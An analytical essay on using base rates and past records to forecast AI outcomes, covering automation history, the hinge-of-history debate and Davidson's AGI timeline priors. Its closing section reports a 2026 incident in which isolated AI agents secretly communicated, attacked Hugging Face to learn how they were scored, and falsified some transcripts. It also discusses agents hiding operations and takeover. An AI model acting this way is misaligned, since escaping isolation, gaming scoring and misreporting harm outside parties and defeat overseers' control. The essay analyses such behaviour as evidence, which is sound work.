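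Faster progress should change sceptics' minds more if it undermines their reasons for thinking that AI would be safe for a long time. Some expected physical tasks to remain difficult for machines, and many expected it to take centuries before AI could overpower humanity. High scores in mathematics are only indirect evidence on either point. Robots that could run a factory without people would be a better test of the claim about physical tasks, and METR's question about AI avoiding shutdown is closer to the issue of overpowering humanity.

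## When should a short record still change beliefs about AI?

Forecasters who compare a case with similar past cases tend to be more accurate than those who don't. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the explanations people wrote for their answers in tournaments run for US intelligence agencies. One question in 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another began to establish a base rate by noting that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017.

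The researchers trained a program to recognise such comparisons and ran it on nearly 97,000 explanations. In the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-led, the correlation between making comparisons and being accurate was 0.32, higher than for any other feature of the writing they measured. In the 2019 tournament it was 0.18. Squaring these modest correlations shows that the habit accounts for about 10 percent of the differences in accuracy between forecasters in the first case and 3 percent in the second.

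Careful people may both look up past cases and forecast well for other reasons. But the Good Judgment Project also ran experiments that randomly assigned some forecasters to up to an hour of training. The trained forecasters' scores were 6 to 12 percent better, depending on the year. The course taught several habits together, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to looking up past cases.

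Most tournament questions closed within about a year, but arguments about AI often concern decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts of things that rarely change. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, so knowledge of the particular case can still improve forecasts over long periods. Karvetski and colleagues found that better forecasters more often weighed opposing considerations. A base rate seems to work best as a starting point.

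### When a good rule becomes automatic

In "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. Others secretly consult a rock that reads "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". The queen promotes the second group because they have always been right. After 500 years no other advisers are left, and then the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

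If the chance of an eruption is 0.1 percent each year, the island has a 61 percent chance of 500 quiet years, so the rock would probably have a perfect record for all that time. But its followers would give the same advice whether or not an eruption was coming, so their advice has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose an honest adviser raises the alarm before 80 percent of eruptions and in 5 percent of quiet years. Her alarm raises the chance of an eruption from 0.1 to 1.6 percent. More than 98 percent of her alarms will be false, but she is the only adviser worth hiring, because only her advice depends on whether an eruption is coming.

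Alexander accepts that such rules are hard to beat, but he also worries that they create false confidence. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that a new invention won't change everything might consult several experts and become 99.999 percent sure, without realising that the experts relied on the same rule. If ten economists reassure a minister about AI and all of them are thinking of the same four waves of automation, the minister still has evidence from only four cases.

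### Conditions for giving a record weight

A record deserves more weight if someone chose the class of cases before knowing the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote its questions about AI's scores on three standard tests in 2022, so it could not leave out tests on which AI later disappointed. The list of foolish fears, such as those of coffee and trains, doesn't meet this condition, because people who use it to dismiss fears of AI already know which fears came to nothing.

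For a short record to count as evidence, failures must also have had a good chance of being recorded. If AI put a tenth of American workers out of a job, the monthly employment figures would soon show it, so a run of months without mass unemployment is a genuine record. The record behind "No AI system has ever secretly worked against its developers" is much weaker, because a system that did so successfully would not appear in it.

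A case counts as a trial only if the harm could have happened. An AI agent that can run programs and use the internet has opportunities to break into other computers. If it never does, that is some evidence that similar agents with similar access won't either. Years of harmless answers from chatbots that could only produce text are almost no evidence about this danger.

For a short record to change beliefs, the rival hypothesis must also have predicted a different record. Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists implied that hospitals would soon need far fewer of them, so the present shortage is evidence against that prediction. Low unemployment in 2026 is only weak evidence against a forecast of near-total automation in the 2030s, because both could easily be true.

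Finally, the new case should work through the same mechanism as the old ones. Software developers who leave the coding to AI and spend more time deciding what to build are moving to new tasks, as workers did after earlier inventions. The jobs record is a fair guide to AI that takes over the coding, but a poor one to AI that could also decide what to build and check the work.

Few records about AI meet all these conditions, but failing one is seldom a reason to ignore a record completely. If a writer selected the cases, or if failures may have gone unrecorded, the true failure rate is probably higher than the list suggests, and a reader can raise their estimate to account for this. Doubts about the mechanism require a separate calculation.

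### Combining the record with the mechanism

Let w be the probability that AI works through the same mechanism as the recorded cases. If it does, the record gives the chance of an exception, r. If it doesn't, the chance of an exception is m, which has to come from an argument about how AI would work instead. Then

chance of an exception = w × r + (1 − w) × m

Suppose m is 50 percent. For the four automation waves, the rule of succession gives an r of 1/6. Someone who is 90 percent sure that AI shares the waves' mechanism gets 0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 20 percent. The table compares this with the result for 24 cases, the number of general-purpose technologies on the longest list.

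| Past cases without an exception | r | w = 0.9 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/6 | 20% | 33% |
| 24 | 1/26 | 8% | 27% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5% | 25% |

Even the short record makes a difference. With no past cases, Laplace's assumptions give an r of 1/2, so the chance of an exception would be 50 percent for any w. Four successes lower that chance to 33 percent for someone who thinks AI is as likely as not to share the mechanism, and to 20 percent for someone who is fairly sure it does.

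A longer record soon stops helping. Let w be the probability that the mechanism is the same, r the chance of an exception if it is, and m the chance if it isn't. Since r can't fall below zero, the overall chance of an exception can't fall below (1 − w) × m, however many cases there are. If m is 50 percent, getting the overall chance below 1 percent requires being more than 98 percent sure that the mechanism is the same. Evidence about AI itself, such as who performs newly invented tasks, might justify that confidence, but more examples from the history of steam and electricity won't.

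Pessimists sometimes skip m and conclude that AI will cause mass unemployment because it differs from earlier machines. But a different mechanism could also leave most people in work, for instance because customers want to deal with people. With m at 10 percent and w at 50 percent, the four-case record gives a 13 percent chance of an exception.

### "This time is different"

People have often said that a new technology or event would break the old patterns, and they have often been wrong. That record helps us estimate w, the probability that AI is like the earlier cases. Suppose critics called each of the four automation waves different in kind and were wrong every time. The rule of succession then gives them a 1 in 6 chance of being right about AI, so w is 5/6. If the chance of an exception is 1/6 when AI is like the earlier cases (r) and 50 percent when it is not (m), the overall chance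 of an exception is 22 percent.

This calculation uses the same four waves to estimate both r and w. It also assumes that a good outcome proves the mechanism was the same. Employment could have recovered after computers for different reasons than after tractors, in which case the critics were wrong only about the result, not the mechanism. People who predict a break from the past are often wrong, but not always. Someone who said in 1800 that wages would escape the pressure of population, or in 1915 that engines would replace horses, would have been right.

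*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) gives an early example of people overrating their own time. In the third century BC, the statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did go on to unify China, but MacAskill thinks such judgements are generally unreliable because people can see what is happening around them much more easily than they can imagine the distant future.

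He tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He defines influence as how much good someone can expect to do by using a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them for later. He starts from the self-sampling assumption, which treats us as a random pick from everyone who ever lives. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, our chance of being among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in 100 million.

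Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial whose result just reaches conventional statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3. The arguments that AI will soon settle humanity's whole future are informal, and he doubts that they can be millions of times stronger than such a trial.

A tiny prior is not always a good reason for doubt. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, yet people rightly believe the order they see. MacAskill replies that a belief in our own importance is more like finding the pack in perfect order, where a plausible alternative is that nobody shuffled the cards. Likewise, someone who concludes that they live at the most important time in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning.

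He accepts that the present is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, and the economy can't keep growing at anything like its current rate. If it grew at even 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, output for every atom in the galaxy would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output. He concludes that human influence could well peak in the next few millennia, but these facts don't convince him that it is peaking now.

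### How low should the starting probability be?

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill's tiny prior assumes a vast future. Most people who call the present a turning point do so because they think humanity might not survive it. If we knew that trillions of people would follow us, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

Mogensen shows that if MacAskill instead claims only that the expected number of future people is vast, the prior is no longer tiny. For example, suppose a raffle has one prize, with a 10 percent chance that the organisers sold ten tickets and a 90 percent chance that they sold a million. The expected number of tickets is about 900,000, but the chance that a given ticket wins is about 1 percent, not 1 in 900,000. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that they sold only ten tickets. If N is the number of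 tickets, the chance of winning is the expected value of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N.

Mogensen applies this to humanity. If there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people in his example are the last generation, each of them has at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

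The correction is right, but its 10 percent chance of being the last generation is close to the point in dispute. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, the same calculation gives a prior of 1 in 770 million. Even with a prior of 1 in 77,000, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 8,600 to raise the claim's probability to 10 percent. Mogensen removes the most extreme version of the argument but doesn't show that the claim is likely.

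MacAskill also argues from history. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could raise storms and knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, so we can do more good than that person could. Since knowledge keeps growing, later generations should be able to do more than we can. This argument also relies on an unbroken record, and Mogensen points out how short that record is. MacAskill mainly compares the present with earlier times, and gives little evidence that those earlier times were more influential than still earlier ones.

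Neither philosopher's figure is a good starting point for most claims about AI. AI could cause lasting mass unemployment without making anyone alive today one of the most influential people in history. A prior of 1 in 6 or 1 in 26 from earlier technologies is much more relevant to a claim about unemployment than a prior of 1 in 100 million. MacAskill's argument is a better reason for caution about the view that AI will soon decide everything that happens afterwards.

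### Counting the years without AGI

The rule of succession can also turn a record of failure into a forecast. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used it to estimate the chance that someone would build AGI by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He asked what it would be reasonable for someone to believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort was going into it and that nobody had succeeded.

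By the end of 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years. Laplace's formula gives an 80 percent chance (65/81) of another 16 years of failure, and so a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this result because the formula also implies that researchers had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance in their first ten. Changing only the length of a trial, from a year to a month, raises the ten-year chance to 99 percent.

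He therefore chose a lower chance for the first year. In his preferred version of the rule, if that chance is 1/N, the chance for the next year after n years of failure is 1/(N+n).

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance by 2036, given none by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

Davidson favoured 1 in 300, which implies a 25 percent chance of success within a century, after comparing several reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 achievements, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the list including only successes. Another was mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year, but he thought this class was the least relevant.

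The start date affects the estimate less than the choice of what counts as a trial. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the result from 8.9 to 12 percent. If each trial is an increase in the computing power used for AI, rather than a year, Davidson's central estimate rises from 4 to 15 percent, because he expected computing power to grow quickly. After combining several versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8 percent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent.

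A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 guide to Davidson's method, called the method useless because a "first trial" at building AGI isn't a clear-cut event with a sensible probability. That is a fair point about research, but it matters less for the forecast. Davidson set the first-year probability by asking how likely success was over several decades, so dividing the same period into months instead of years would hardly change the answer. The bigger problem is that those judgements were, as he admitted, highly subjective.

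His method also ignores how close researchers are to success, which he warned some people would consider the most important evidence. By late 2026 it clearly is, since AI has gone in six years from struggling with school word problems to settling famous open questions in mathematics. If AGI by his definition hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, mechanically applying the 1 in 300 version would mean counting those years as six more failures and lowering the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.6 percent. The formula gives a chance of about 1 in 370 for 2027 alone, while Paul Christiano gives about one in three for superintelligence, which is harder to build than AGI, within a year if development doesn't slow.

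An 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 was a reasonable starting estimate in 2021 for someone who knew only what Davidson's imaginary hermit knew, but it is now far too low to use as a forecast. If AGI does arrive by 2036, that alone won't prove the estimate foolish, because events with an 8 percent chance happen about one time in twelve. It would, however, favour a 50 percent estimate over Davidson's by a likelihood ratio of about 6.

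### A near miss in July 2026

Near misses are often much stronger evidence than years without incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

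Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI companies understand their agents well enough to contain them. The probability of no catastrophe by that summer might have been 99 percent if the companies understand them that well and 95 percent if they don't, a likelihood ratio of only 1.04 in the companies' favour. The probability of an incident like this one might have been 2 percent if they do and 20 percent if they don't, a ratio of 10 against them. Together, these lower the reader's estimate to about 9 percent. The probabilities are invented, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would make the lack of a catastrophe more informative than the incident.

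As with the Shuttle's O-rings, it matters whether the designers expected the damage. OpenAI had planned for its agents not to talk to each other at all, rather than to talk and be stopped in time. But the 1,200 agents are not 1,200 independent cases, because they took part in the same test and learned from one another. They also can't be used to estimate the rate of misbehaviour, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and METR analysed only those that had used the message board.

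People disagree about how close the incident came to something worse. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She had expected to find a few agents trying to steal answers. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent that altered a test or read a file it shouldn't have. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from such cases to an AI takeover, which would begin inside the AI company itself. She expects agents to be able to keep a hidden operation running there within another six months.

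Cotra's surprise is good evidence that agents' behaviour had changed faster than a well-informed observer expected. Her claim of "more than halfway" is harder to assess, because it extrapolates from one jump on an untested scale. The agents were pursuing a better score, not power, and they made little effort to hide from people. Better isolation might have prevented the whole episode. Cotra replies that agents trying to deceive human investigators could have hidden the evidence much better, so the next incident may be less visible.

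There is already some reason to worry about what gets recorded. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI invited the investigators and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also admits that it was aware while drafting that its work might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders.

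If companies report no similar incidents in 2027, they may have fixed the problem or stopped publishing, or agents may have become better at hiding. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether the agents in such incidents would have gone further in other circumstances, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. A year without reported incidents would be much more reassuring if outsiders had been free to look for them.
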